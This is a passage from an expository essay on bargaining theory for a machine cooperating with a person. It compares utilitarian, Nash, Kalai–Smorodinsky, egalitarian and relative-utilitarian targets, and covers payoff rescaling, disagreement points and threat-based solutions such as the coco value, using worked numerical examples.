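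The theorem does not fix those constants. Counting both sides equally requires the further assumption of impartiality and units that can be compared. If the person's units count between about 1.2 and 3 times as much as the machine's, the weighted total is highest at B instead of A, and above 3 it is highest at C.

Harsanyi also argued for equal weights in another way. Imagine someone who has an even chance of being either party and wants the highest expected payoff. That payoff is 20 under the utilitarian target, 19 under the Nash target and 15 under the egalitarian target, so this person would choose A. The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose if they did not know their own position, but argued in 1971 that they would make the worst position as good as possible. In the project game, the worse-off party receives 0 under the utilitarian target, 11 under Nash, 12 under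 Kalai–Smorodinsky and 15 under the egalitarian target, so Rawls's chooser would pick the egalitarian target.

Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about risk. Harsanyi's side can argue that the payoffs already include each person's attitude to risk. Anyone who values an even chance of 40 or 0 as highly as a certain 20 has already taken into account how bad it is to end up with 0, so extra caution would count this twice. Rawls answered that the choosers have no grounds for assigning even odds, and that some positions might be intolerable. The second reason is weak in the project game, because the person can always refuse to work and is no worse off at A than without the machine.

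Tossou and colleagues give the egalitarian target's link to Rawls as a reason for choosing it, but the link is loose. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, and about goods such as income and rights. He cared how well off people were, not how much they gained over a disagreement point. If the person were 10 units behind the machine at the disagreement point, equal gains would leave the person 10 units behind.

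Several objections apply to Harsanyi's theorem itself. An adviser who weights both sides equally is indifferent between (20, 0) in every round and (0, 20) in every round, and must therefore be indifferent between either of these and taking turns. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that fairness in distribution can matter in its own right, so a fair procedure may be better than favouring one side. Amartya Sen questioned whether numbers that represent choices between lotteries measure well-being at all. If they do not, adding them up does not give total well-being. The theorem also needs both parties to agree on the probabilities, and it generally fails when they do not, as may well happen when a machine and a person have different information.

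### Agreeing before or after the facts are known

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, gave another argument for maximizing the sum of payoffs. He proved that an efficient rule must be utilitarian if it satisfies a linearity condition, meaning that it makes no difference whether the parties apply the rule before or after they learn which situation they are in.

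Suppose that a coin toss will permanently decide whether the machine and the person play the project game or a mirror image of it with their payoffs swapped. If they wait for the toss and then apply the egalitarian rule, each gets 15 either way. If they agree before the toss to play whichever project gives one side 40 and the other nothing, each has an even chance of getting 40, for an expected payoff of 20. The egalitarian rule selects this plan before the toss but selects 15 each after it. The utilitarian rule selects the 40-unit project both before and after the toss.

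Myerson also showed that the egalitarian rule satisfies a weaker condition, which Rachmilevitch's paper on gradual negotiations describes as the requirement that early agreement should hurt no one. In the example, agreeing early raises both sides' expected payoffs from 15 to 20. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy this condition together with efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

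The Nash rule satisfies the other two requirements, so it must sometimes violate this one. Suppose the pair is equally likely to play the project game or to divide 20 units in any way they like. If they wait to learn which they face, the Nash rule gives them (27, 11) in the first case and (10, 10) in the second, for expected payoffs of (18.5, 10.5). If they apply the rule in advance, their expected payoffs are about (15.9, 13.5). The machine would therefore want to wait, while the person would want to settle now.

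The timing argument depends on the parties keeping their word. After the toss, one side receives 40 in every round and the other receives nothing. A partner who took that gamble knowingly has a reason to accept the result. But a machine usually meets a person whose situation is already settled, and that person may not be persuaded that they would have agreed to a gamble nobody offered them. They also lose nothing if they stop cooperating. The argument is more convincing when the uncertainty repeats, because with a fresh toss in every round both sides would actually average 20. That would be a different repeated game, however, and the egalitarian rule would also select (20, 20) in it.

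Proportional rules have their own timing property, which does not require agreed probabilities. Suppose the pair does not yet know whether project B will become available. Equal gains would give each side 13.3 without B and 15 with it. While they wait, they can promise each other at least 10 in case the talks break down. This raises both fallbacks equally, so the final target stays the same in either case. Rachmilevitch proves that, given three weak background conditions, only the proportional rules always allow a protective promise of this kind. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not always allow one, so its users might argue over the promise.

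### When the largest total leaves one side worse off

The utilitarian target does not depend on the disagreement payoffs, which are what the players would get without an agreement. The sum of the gains is the sum of the payoffs minus the sum of the disagreement payoffs, and the second sum is the same for every outcome, so it does not affect which outcome is best. By contrast, *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* characterises the egalitarian rule for two players partly by requiring that a better disagreement payoff always raise a player's payoff at the target.

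Ignoring what players would get without an agreement can make a target impossible to sustain. In the cooperate-or-defect game from Tossou and colleagues, the largest total leaves the first player with 0.1, below its security value of 0.3, so no threat could make it accept this outcome. The egalitarian target gives each player about 0.92, and its total is only about 0.05 below the maximum. Still, many studies of several players learning together have aimed for the largest total reward, according to Tossou and colleagues.

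The obvious fix is to maximise the total only over outcomes that give each player at least its disagreement payoff. In this game, the players would then mix the two outcomes in which only one of them defects, so that the first player averages exactly 0.3 and the second about 1.59, for a total of about 1.89. This restriction lowers the total only slightly and makes the target individually rational, meaning that neither player does worse than it could by refusing to cooperate.

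But the first player still gains nothing from cooperating. Sustaining this target therefore depends on a player who is indifferent about leaving, and a small misjudgement of that player's payoffs could mean that leaving is the better choice for them. A designer could require each side to gain at least some minimum amount, but the size of that minimum would then determine how the surplus is shared, and the utilitarian principle gives no way to set it.

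The restricted sum also loses the timing property. Suppose a coin toss decides which player has which role in this game. If the players plan before the toss, each expects 0.95 from the unrestricted total, and the restriction has no effect because this is well above 0.3. If they plan after the toss, the restriction applies and the expected payoff falls to about 0.94 each. The difference is small, but supporters of the restricted sum can no longer appeal to Myerson's linearity theorem.

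In the project game the repair changes nothing, since A gives the person exactly the disagreement payoff of 0.

### What equality costs in the project game

| Target | Machine | Person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Nash | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Egalitarian | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Each of the first 11 units for the person lowers the total by less than a fifth of a unit. After that, each unit lowers it by 2, so moving from the Nash target to the egalitarian target lowers the total by 8.

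Someone who prefers A to B must think that a unit for the person is worth less than about 1.2 units for the machine. Someone who values only the weighted total and prefers the egalitarian target to B must think it is worth at least 3. A wide range of moral views falls between those values, and all of them favour B. An egalitarian can reply that equality matters for its own sake and that no exchange rate between units captures it. This position is coherent, but in the project game it means a large loss in total payoff.

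The utilitarian target can jump when a payoff changes slightly. The total changes at a constant rate along each straight stretch of the frontier, so it is always largest at a corner or along a whole edge. If A gave the machine 37 instead of 40, B would have the largest total and the person's payoff would jump from 0 to 11. If A gave it 38, the two projects and every mixture of them would tie. When the parties divide a fixed sum and each party's payoff rises one for one with its share, every efficient division has the same total, so the utilitarian rule doesn't determine how to share the sum.

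Munoz de Cote and Littman call the egalitarian point the fairest efficient solution, but the point they define may not be efficient, because they maximise the smaller gain without a tie-break. In the game with projects E, F and G, E would qualify even though F is better for the machine and no worse for the person. Leximin corrects this by breaking the tie in favour of F.

The claim that the egalitarian target is the fairest is harder to defend. Munoz de Cote and Littman themselves say that other points can be justified, including the Nash solution. The egalitarian target is the fairest if fairness means making the difference between the two gains as small as possible. But the machine would do better by taking turns, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule treats both sides equally in another sense, by giving them the same fraction of their ideal gains. Equal gains also do not correct an unfair starting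 point, since each side keeps whatever advantage it had at disagreement.

The strongest reason to choose equal gains over these alternatives is that the units are comparable, so 15 for the machine is the same benefit as 15 for the person.

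## What happens to each target when payoffs are rescaled

The payoff table does not show whether 15 for the machine is the same benefit as 15 for the person. Each column describes only one player's preferences, and the method that produces the numbers does not fix their unit.

In the person's column, we give refusal the number 0 and C, the person's favourite, any positive number, say 20. To find the number for B, we offer the person a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields C with probability p and refusal otherwise. We raise p until the person is indifferent between the two. If this happens at p = 0.55, B's number is 0.55 × 20 = 11. The person's preferences determine the 0.55, but we chose the 20, and if we had chosen 100, B's number would have been 55. The same procedure for the machine, with A as its favourite, gives a probability of 0.675 for B.

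A machine that reads the payoff table therefore has to decide whether the two columns share a unit. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, says that without a shared unit the utilitarian solution is, strictly speaking, not well defined. Only multiplying a player's payoffs causes this problem. Adding a constant to all of them changes the disagreement payoff by the same amount, so every gain stays the same.

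### One game on four scales

Suppose we multiply all of the person's payoffs by k and leave the machine's unchanged. The table shows each rule's target for four values of k, converted back to the original units so that each entry describes what the pair would do.

| k | Egalitarian | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (8.6, 17.1) | A: (40, 0) | (27, 11) | (24, 12) |
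| 1 | (15, 15) | A: (40, 0) | (27, 11) | (24, 12) |
| 2 | (24, 12) | B: (27, 11) | (27, 11) | (24, 12) |
| 4 | (30.9, 7.7) | C: (0, 20) | (27, 11) | (24, 12) |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky targets do not move, although people in bargaining experiments do not always ignore such changes of scale.

The egalitarian rule now equalizes the machine's payoff x and k times the person's payoff y, so its target is the frontier point where x/y = k. Every point between the two ends of the frontier is therefore the egalitarian target for some k. The utilitarian totals are 40 for A, 27 + 11k for B and 20k for C, so the target switches from A to B at k = 13/11 and from B to C at k = 3, as already seen with Harsanyi's weighted sum.

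When k is larger, the person's payoffs equal the machine's after fewer rounds of C, so the egalitarian rule gives the person less. But the person's larger payoffs also add more to the total, so the utilitarian rule gives the person more.

This matters if the machine builds its table from what the person tells it. Pivato points out that players can easily manipulate the utilitarian solution by rescaling the utilities they declare. A person who wants C in every round only has to report numbers more than three times as large as the true ones. Under the egalitarian rule, the same person would report smaller numbers, and halving them raises the person's payoff from 15 to 17.1.

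We can also read k as a judgement that one unit for the person counts as much as k units for the machine. Each row of the table is then right for somebody who accepts its value of k, but the difficulty is justifying that value. Money sometimes provides a justification, as in the cases Rachmilevitch describes where the numbers stand for willingness to pay.

If the players can pay each other, they can use the exchange rate between their payoffs. Suppose the machine can pass payoff to the person one for one in the original units. Playing A and paying the person 20 gives (20, 20), and no schedule of projects has a larger total. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would all select this outcome. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* argues that a model without such payments leaves out the trade-off between making one person happier and making the other happier, and that the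 Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky targets in that model may be inefficient. In this example, the machine would get less than at its Nash target without payments, so it has no reason to propose them. What people will pay also depends on how much money they have, so it is an imperfect measure of how much they benefit.

### Scaling both sides to the same best case

Without a real exchange rate, the usual approach is to take the scale from the game itself by rescaling each player's payoffs so that disagreement is 0 and the ideal gain is 1. In the project game, this is the rescaling from the Kalai–Smorodinsky proof, and it affects the targets in the same way as k = 2. B becomes (0.675, 0.55), which are the two probabilities from the lotteries.

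Equal gains on this scale are equal fractions of the ideal gains, so equalising them gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Pivato calls the relative egalitarian solution. Maximising the sum of the gains on this scale gives *relative utilitarianism*. The sum is 1 at A and at C, 1.2 at the Kalai–Smorodinsky target and 1.225 at B, so relative utilitarianism selects B.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice. Karni and Weymark (2024) list six such derivations and add another. In most of these, relative utilitarianism is a way for a society to rank its options. Pivato treats it as a bargaining rule, so he considers only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than at disagreement.

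One of his arguments imagines an arbitrator who ranks entire bargaining rules. He makes three assumptions about her:

- she prefers a rule that is never worse for anyone and sometimes better;
- her ranking respects lotteries between rules, even if the odds differ from one bargaining problem to the next;
- she is indifferent between the rule that always gives one player its ideal gain and the other nothing, and the rule that does the reverse.

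The last two assumptions require the arbitrator to regard A, C and every mixture of them as equally good in the project game. A lottery that yields B with probability 0.82 and refusal otherwise has expected payoffs of about (22, 9). This point is on the line between A and C, so the arbitrator ranks the lottery level with them. To reach this line with a lottery between another target and refusal, the probability of the target must be 0.83 for the Kalai–Smorodinsky target and 0.89 for the egalitarian target. An outcome that reaches the line at a lower probability is better, so B ranks first.

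The arbitrator's indifference involves a comparison between people. Because the odds may differ from problem to problem, she cannot just regard the two one-sided rules as equally bad overall. She has to be indifferent between A and C in this game, and between the two players' best cases in every other game, however much either player has at stake. Anyone who thinks that 40 for the machine outweighs 20 for the person, or the reverse, will reject this.

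Pivato's other argument resembles Harsanyi's. Someone who expects a long random series of bargaining problems, with an equal chance of each role in each one, would do best on average with the ordinary utilitarian rule. Among rules unaffected by rescaling, relative utilitarianism does best, at least for a certain class of random problems. Peitler (2023) shows in *Rational Bargaining* that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies some standard axioms and the requirement that randomising between actions make the bargainers neither strictly better off nor strictly worse off.

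The rule can disadvantage one side, however. If the pair discovers project D, which pays (36, 8), the target moves from B to D, where the scaled sum is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. The person's payoff falls from 11 to 8, a larger drop than under the Nash rule. This leaves them with less than the 10 they would get from taking turns between A and C.

Relative utilitarianism also violates Nash's independence axiom. If C's payoff to the person then fell from 20 to 13, the target would return from D to B, although D would still be available and neither target uses C. Dhillon and Mertens argue that a rule that respects strength of preference has to depend on other options. To learn how strongly someone prefers one option to another, we have to see how they compare both with further options, as we did for B with the lottery over C and refusal. Dhillon and Mertens were defending a departure from Arrow's independence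 condition, under which a group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two, but the same reasoning applies to any bargaining rule that takes its scale from the game.

Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, looks for a rule that gives the same answer whether the parties measure their gains over no agreement or their sacrifices from their ideal. When payoffs are rescaled so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and the ideal gains are at (1, 1), any such rule must select a point between the utilitarian and equal-gain points. In the project game, that range runs from (27, 11) to (24, 12).

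### What a common scale hides

Pivato describes relative utilitarianism as "effectively legislating" that one player's best case is morally equivalent to the other's. As a result, strong and weak interests count alike. Suppose A spares the machine's owner a serious loss while C saves the person a short walk. On the 0-to-1 scale, both best cases are worth 1, so a machine that has only the scaled table cannot determine which interest is stronger. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian targets would be the same if the owner stood to avoid the short walk and the person the serious loss.

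Rachmilevitch defends invariance for the case in which people divide a resource. Combined with efficiency, it implies that your share does not depend on how intensely your partner wants theirs. He suggests viewing this as a principle of justice, because it stops you from taking advantage of a partner whose willingness to pay is low. I find this persuasive when the partner would pay little because they have little money, but much less so when the reason is that they hardly care. *Fair Utilitarianism* treats 0-to-1 scaling as one of several proposals for measuring individual utilities.

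The choice of zero also matters. Many versions of the scaling give 0 to a player's worst payoff instead of its disagreement payoff. Treutlein argues against choosing a compromise by adding normalised utilities, because it can leave an agent worse off than having no compromise. This can happen in the cooperate-or-defect game from Tossou and colleagues. If we scale each player's payoffs from its lowest to its highest, mutual cooperation has a sum of about 0.86, and a round in which exactly one player defects has a sum of 1. Taking turns defecting therefore ties with a schedule in which only the second player ever defects, even though that schedule leaves the first player below its security value. Pivato's version excludes such an outcome because it measures gains from the disagreement point and drops everything below it.

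Research on learning in repeated games often starts with payoffs scaled this way. In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall (2014) studies *expert algorithms*, which choose each round among ready-made strategies, or experts, based on how well they seem to work against the current partner. He assumes "for simplicity" that each player's payoffs range from 0 in its worst cell of the payoff table to 1 in its best.

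This rescaling is harmless for his main purpose, because he judges an algorithm by comparing its payoffs with what its best expert would have earned, not with the other player's payoffs. The agent also has no single target. It builds experts for many schedules of one or two joint actions, as long as each player gets more than its security value and the agent can make compliance the partner's best response. But the scale does affect how the agent punishes. Some experts keep a running total of what the partner has gained by departing from the schedule, and attack until the total returns to zero. The first departure adds an extra 0.1 to that total, which is a tenth of the partner's payoff range in any game, however much or little is at stake.

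The scaling would matter much more if a designer used such a table to choose a target. Scaling the project game this way gives the k = 2 row. Choosing equal payoffs from that row would then give the Kalai–Smorodinsky target, and choosing the largest total would give the relative utilitarian target. The designer might believe they had used the plain egalitarian rule in the first case or the plain utilitarian rule in the second.

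Even then, scaling the cells does not always equalize the ideal gains. In one of Crandall's examples, the Security Game, the players' security values are 0.84 and 0.33, and they can gain at most about 0.16 and 0.39 above them, respectively. Both players' payoffs run from 0 to 1, yet one has more than twice as much to gain from cooperation as the other. The stakes in the scaled table are therefore still unequal, though they differ from those in the original units.

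### Where equal gains and the largest total agree

At a scale of k = 27/11 (about 2.45), project B gives each side 27, so the egalitarian rule selects B. The utilitarian rule also selects B, because the total is 54 at B, about 49 at C and 40 at A. B is also the Nash target, and the three rules agree because this scale equalizes the two sides' payoffs there.

In any two-player bargaining problem, payoffs can be rescaled so that the egalitarian and utilitarian targets agree, and whenever they agree, they do so at the Nash target. The proof of Nash's theorem already gave such a rescaling, which puts the Nash target at (1, 1), where the gains are equal and their total is the largest possible. To see why agreement happens only there, suppose that on some scale a target gives each player a gain of g and has the largest total, 2g. Two gains that add up to at most 2g have a product of at most g²,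 so this target has the largest product of gains. Rescaling does not change which point has the largest product, so it is the Nash target on the original scale too.

Rachmilevitch credits Harsanyi with first showing, in 1959, that such a scale exists. Lloyd Shapley built a general theory on the idea in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), which accepts an outcome as the value of a game only if some scaling factors make it both equitable and efficient, meaning that it gives the largest total. Yaari (1981), in *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash*, re-examined the approach as a theory of distributive justice.

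The result also leads to a new argument for the Nash rule. Suppose we are unsure whether to aim for equal gains or the largest total, and want each player to get at least the smaller of its payoffs under the two rules. When k = 1, the only requirement is that the machine get at least 15, and every point between the egalitarian and utilitarian targets qualifies. When k = 2, the machine must get at least 24 and the person at least 11. When k = 27/11, the two rules agree, so the machine must get at least 27 and the person at least 11, and only B qualifies. A rule unaffected by rescaling must therefore select B at every scale. Rachmilevitch proves that for two players the Nash solution is the only continuous, rescaling-invariant rule that always meets this requirement. With three or more players, no rescaling-invariant rule does.

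He has a matching result for Kalai–Smorodinsky that replaces the utilitarian rule with the *equal-loss* rule, under which both players give up the same amount from their ideal gains. When k = 2, both ideal gains are 40, and at (24, 12) both players gain 24 and give up 16. Gains and losses are both equal at that point, so the same kind of argument leaves only the Kalai–Smorodinsky target.

The Nash target determines the exchange rate of 27/11 between the machine and the person, so the rate cannot justify the target. If the pair discovers project D, the Nash target moves to (30, 10) and the rate rises to 3, although neither party's interests have changed. Someone with a view about how much the person's interests matter should apply that view directly rather than treat the Nash rate as the right one.

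### Why a ranking is not enough

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky targets can both move when the gaps between a player's payoffs change but the order of those payoffs stays the same, as in the earlier example with squared costs. In each row below, the person prefers C to B and B to refusal, and only B's position between refusal and C changes.

| B's payoff to the person | Nash target | Kalai–Smorodinsky target |
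|---|---|---|
| 5 | (20, 10) | (20, 10) |
| 11 | (27, 11) | (24, 12) |
| 16 | (27, 16) | (28.4, 14.2) |

When B is worth only 5 to the person, the pair does better by alternating between A and C, so it never works on B. When B is worth 16, the Nash rule selects it in every round. In the lottery procedure, these rows correspond to probabilities of 0.25, 0.55 and 0.8, which depend partly on the person's attitude to risk.

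Shapley proved, in the version of his paper published in 1969, that for two players no acceptable rule can rely only on the players' orders of preference. Safra and Samet (2004) sketch the proof in *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players*. The proof changes both players' payoffs so that the bargaining problem as a whole stays the same but nearly every outcome in it moves.

Suppose B is unavailable and the pair can only divide the rounds between A and C. On the 0-to-1 scale, if the pair plays A in a fraction u of the rounds, the machine gets u and the person gets 1 − u, so the frontier is the straight line on which the two payoffs add up to 1. Now replace the machine's payoff u by u² and the person's payoff v by 1 − (1 − v)². Each change preserves that player's order of preference. The payoffs become (u², 1 − u²), which still add up to 1, so the frontier is the same line.

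A rule that uses only the two players' preference orderings must select the same schedule before and after the change. The payoff region and the disagreement point are also the same, so the rule must select the same pair of payoffs. The change must therefore leave the selected point where it was. This rules out taking turns, because (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.25, 0.75). On the frontier, only u = 0 and u = 1 satisfy u² = u, and each gives one player everything. The only other fixed points are the disagreement point, which wastes the whole surplus, and the ideal point, which the players cannot reach.

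This result also applies to the egalitarian rule, which needs no information about gaps but does compare one player's gains with the other's. Safra and Samet note that any order-preserving change leaves the rule's choice the same, as long as the same change applies to both players. If we square both players' gains, for instance, equal gains stay equal. But the proof changes the two players' numbers differently, which can make equal gains unequal and so change the rule's choice.

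The impossibility holds only for two players. For three, Shapley found a rule that is efficient, treats everyone alike and uses only the players' preference orderings. Safra and Samet extended it to larger groups.

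## What counts as disagreement, and how much it moves the target

The targets so far are based on the machine and the person both getting nothing if they fail to agree, which fits a person with no other use for their time. Suppose instead that the person can refuse in any round and do work alone that is worth 5 to them. The disagreement point is now (0, 5). The projects' payoffs and the frontier don't change, but most of the targets move along the frontier. An outside option worth 10 moves them further.

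| Rule | No outside option | Outside option of 5 | Outside option of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (15, 15) | (11.25, 16.25) | (7.5, 17.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (24, 12) | (19.4, 13.5) | (14.5, 15.2) |
| Nash | (27, 11) | (22.5, 12.5) | (15, 15) |
| Utilitarian | (40, 0) | (40, 0) | (40, 0) |
| Utilitarian, nobody below disagreement | (40, 0) | (34.1, 5) | (28.2, 10) |

With an outside option of 5, the person's gain between C and B is 15 − x/3, where x is the machine's payoff. The two gains are equal at x = 11.25. Their product, x(15 − x/3), peaks at x = 22.5, which the pair can reach by choosing B in five rounds out of six and C in the sixth. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the outside option reduces the person's ideal gain from 20 to 15. The machine's ideal gain falls from 40 to 34.1 because the person will no longer accept A in every round. Each side gets about 57 per cent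 of its ideal gain, compared with 60 per cent before.

The utilitarian target stays at A, but the person now refuses it. Among outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point, the largest total comes from playing A in six rounds out of eleven and B in the other five. The person then averages exactly 5 and the machine keeps the whole surplus, so the person again loses nothing by leaving.

### Axioms about changes in the disagreement point

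The most basic requirement is that a player should not lose when its own disagreement payoff rises and everything else stays the same. William Thomson showed in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) that the best-known solutions meet this requirement, including the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules. The utilitarian rule meets it trivially because its target does not depend on the disagreement point.

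The rules differ in how strongly they respond to a better outside option. In the project game, each unit of outside option raises the person's egalitarian payoff by a quarter of a unit. The Nash target stays at B until the outside option exceeds 2, because B is a corner of the frontier. After that, each unit raises the person's payoff by half a unit. Unlike the egalitarian rule, the Nash rule therefore fails the stricter requirement that a better disagreement payoff must always raise a player's payoff.

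A stronger axiom requires that nobody else gain when one player's disagreement payoff rises. It adds nothing for an efficient rule with two players, because one player can gain on the frontier only if the other loses. *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (Bossert, 1994) reports Thomson's finding that, with three or more players, the egalitarian rule still satisfies the axiom but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules do not.

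For example, suppose three people divide their rounds between two projects. One project pays the first and third players 1 each, and the other pays the second player 1. The Nash rule gives the first project two thirds of the rounds. If the first player gains an outside option of 0.5, that share rises to about 0.79, and the third player's payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.79 although its own position has not changed. The egalitarian rule avoids this windfall, but it changes the payoffs from 0.5 each to 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, so the third player has to discard 0.5 of the 0.75 it earns.

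Bossert's own axiom concerns shifts in bargaining power, where one player's disagreement payoff rises and another's falls. It requires that no other player gain more than the first or lose more than the second. With three or more players, the egalitarian rule is the only continuous, weakly efficient rule that satisfies the axiom and leaves nobody below the disagreement point. As Bossert acknowledges, even stating the axiom requires comparing one player's gains with another's.

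Another axiom, included in *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, matters more for repeated play. It requires that moving the disagreement point towards the target leave the target unchanged. Partners who begin to cooperate may come to regard their current arrangement as the new fallback, and under this axiom recalculating from there gives the same target. In the project game, the Nash and egalitarian rules satisfy the axiom, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not. If the pair has come halfway from (0, 0) to the Kalai–Smorodinsky target of (24, 12), recalculating moves that target to about (24.3, 11.9).

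### Where the disagreement point comes from

Kıbrıs notes that in the bargaining model an agreement needs everyone's consent, but any one party can cause disagreement by refusing. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) quote a distinction that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten drew in 1972 between *fixed threats*, where the situation determines the payoffs after a breakdown, and *variable threats*, where each side can choose how to retaliate and commit to doing so.

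*Security values* are the usual disagreement point in work on repeated games. Munoz de Cote and Littman compute them by solving two zero-sum games. In each, one player maximizes its own payoff while the other tries to minimize it. A machine can find its own security value from its own payoffs and the available actions, but it needs the person's payoffs to find the person's value. Security values set the floor for a target, but they are less convincing as a forecast of what follows a breakdown, because few failed partnerships turn into permanent attacks.

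A *one-shot Nash equilibrium* describes partners who stop planning ahead and each do what is best for them in the current round. It is the natural fallback where they cannot avoid affecting each other, as with two firms in one market. The machine has to know both sides' payoffs to use it. The game may also have several equilibria, and the choice between them can determine the target. In the project game, both players naming B is a one-shot equilibrium, and so is both refusing. If the machine takes B's payoffs, (27, 11), as the fallback, no outcome can improve on them for one side without hurting the other, so the target is B under every rule that protects the disagreement payoffs.

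The *payoffs before cooperation began* are the right fallback when a breakdown restores the old state of affairs. In Kıbrıs's example, a country negotiating to join the European Union keeps its existing tariff if the talks fail. A machine could estimate these payoffs from how the person managed before it arrived, without working out what either side would do in a conflict. The estimate is out of date if the person has since lost clients or fallen out of practice.

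If disagreement means *walking away*, each side gets the best it can find elsewhere. This is the right measure when both can leave freely. The machine must estimate the value of options outside the payoff table, such as using other tools, working with other colleagues or doing without, and its estimates may be wrong.

The remaining candidate is the outcome of *threats that the players choose* in order to improve their bargaining position.

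### Nash's theory of threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to variable threats. Each player commits to a threat, a strategy that it will carry out if the two fail to agree. The payoffs from playing the two threats against each other become the disagreement point, and the Nash bargaining solution selects the target. The threats are in equilibrium when neither player could raise its payoff at the target by changing its own threat. An earlier version, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), described two ways to derive the solution, one from axioms and one from a model of the negotiation.

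Treutlein describes the two axioms that Nash added. The first is that removing some of a player's strategies must never help that player. The second is that, for each player, there must be some way to restrict both players to one strategy each without raising that player's payoff. In two-player games, the threat equilibrium gives a unique result.

Threats make no difference in the original project game, because neither side can push the other below 0. Treutlein gives a game in which they matter, a prisoner's dilemma where the second player has an additional, harmful action.

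| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects | Second player attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| **First player defects** | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

The Nash target depends on which fallback we use.

| Disagreement point | Payoffs there | Nash target |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium: both defect | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Chosen threats: first defects, second attacks | (−3, 2) | (2.5, 4.75) |
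| Security values | (−3, 3) | (2, 5) |

Under the threat theory, the first player gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both defected. Attacking would give the second player one unit less than defecting, but the threat works without being carried out.

Using security values as the disagreement point is even worse for the first player. The first player's −3 assumes that the second player attacks, while the second player's 3 assumes that it defects to protect itself. The second player cannot do both in the same round, and no schedule of play gives (−3, 3). Using this point therefore assumes that the second player can attack without lowering its own payoff. The egalitarian rule, which Munoz de Cote and Littman apply to security values, also selects (2, 5) here. An agent can therefore propose a target that depends on a threat nobody has made.

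Treutlein raises two objections to threat points. First, they require players to commit to actions that would be against their interests if the talks failed, which people often cannot do credibly. Second, they reward coercion, which a rational agent should arguably refuse to give in to. On this view, if an opponent commits to a threat, one should not use the threatened outcome as the baseline for measuring gains from agreement. On the first objection, however, Abreu and Pearce (2015) argue in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts, and they extend Nash's result to that setting.

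### The cooperative–competitive value

When players can pay each other, the effect of threats takes a simple form. Let M be the largest total payoff, and let the threats lead to payoffs d₁ and d₂. Since a payment moves one unit from one player to the other, a symmetric rule splits the surplus equally. The first player then gets

d₁ + (M − d₁ − d₂)/2 = M/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Threats do not change the largest total, M, so the first player wants d₁ − d₂ to be as large as possible and the second wants it as small as possible. This zero-sum game has a single value, v. The first player gets (M + v)/2 and the second gets (M − v)/2. Kalai and Kalai call these payoffs the *cooperative–competitive value*, or coco value. They show that the threat solutions of Nash, Raiffa, Selten, and Kalai and Rosenthal all give the same payoffs when players can pay each other.

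Their main example has two hot-dog sellers, who each choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. If they choose the same place, they split its customers. The largest total is $240, with the first seller at the airport and the second at the beach, and each seller starts from half of it, $120. In the zero-sum game both go to the beach, where the first earns $50 and the second $100. Half of that $50 difference, $25, shifts to the second seller, so the coco value is (95, 145). To reach it, the second seller pays the first $55 a day for staying at the airport.

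The threat is harmless here because each seller would go to the beach in its own interest anyway. But the coco value can still reward harm. In the prisoner's dilemma with an attack, it is (1.5, 6.5), whereas splitting the surplus over mutual defection equally would give (4, 4). Unlike security values, the formula counts the harm an attack does to the attacker, so attacking helps only if it hurts the partner more. If the attack does not hurt the attacker at all, the attacker receives half of the partner's harm as payment. Diffractor (2022) objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that a player who finds a way to do something the other would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not doing it. Everyone then has a reason to invent new ways to hurt others, even if nobody ever uses them.

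A related theory, in Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), starts from the axiom that all players receive the same amount if no group of them has an effective threat. In the project game with payments, neither side has an effective threat, so the coco value is (20, 20). If the machine could impose a loss of 10 on the person without losing anything itself, the coco value would give the machine 25 and the person 15.

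Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value from axioms that include *monotonicity in actions*, the requirement that taking an action away from a player cannot raise that player's payoff. This is essentially the same as Nash's first axiom about threats. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on decision theory, argues that monotonicity in actions is the axiom to reject. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel will get the other to swerve, so taking away the ability to steer can raise a driver's payoff.

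The proof of the coco theorem relies on the axiom at this point. It first restricts a player to its best strategy from the zero-sum game, so that the player always does at least as well as its partner once the scales are adjusted. It then restores the player's other actions, assuming that they cannot lower its payoff. Diffractor objects that being willing to pay someone whom circumstances force to harm you does not imply being willing to pay someone who could choose otherwise.

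### Do the alternatives remove the incentive?

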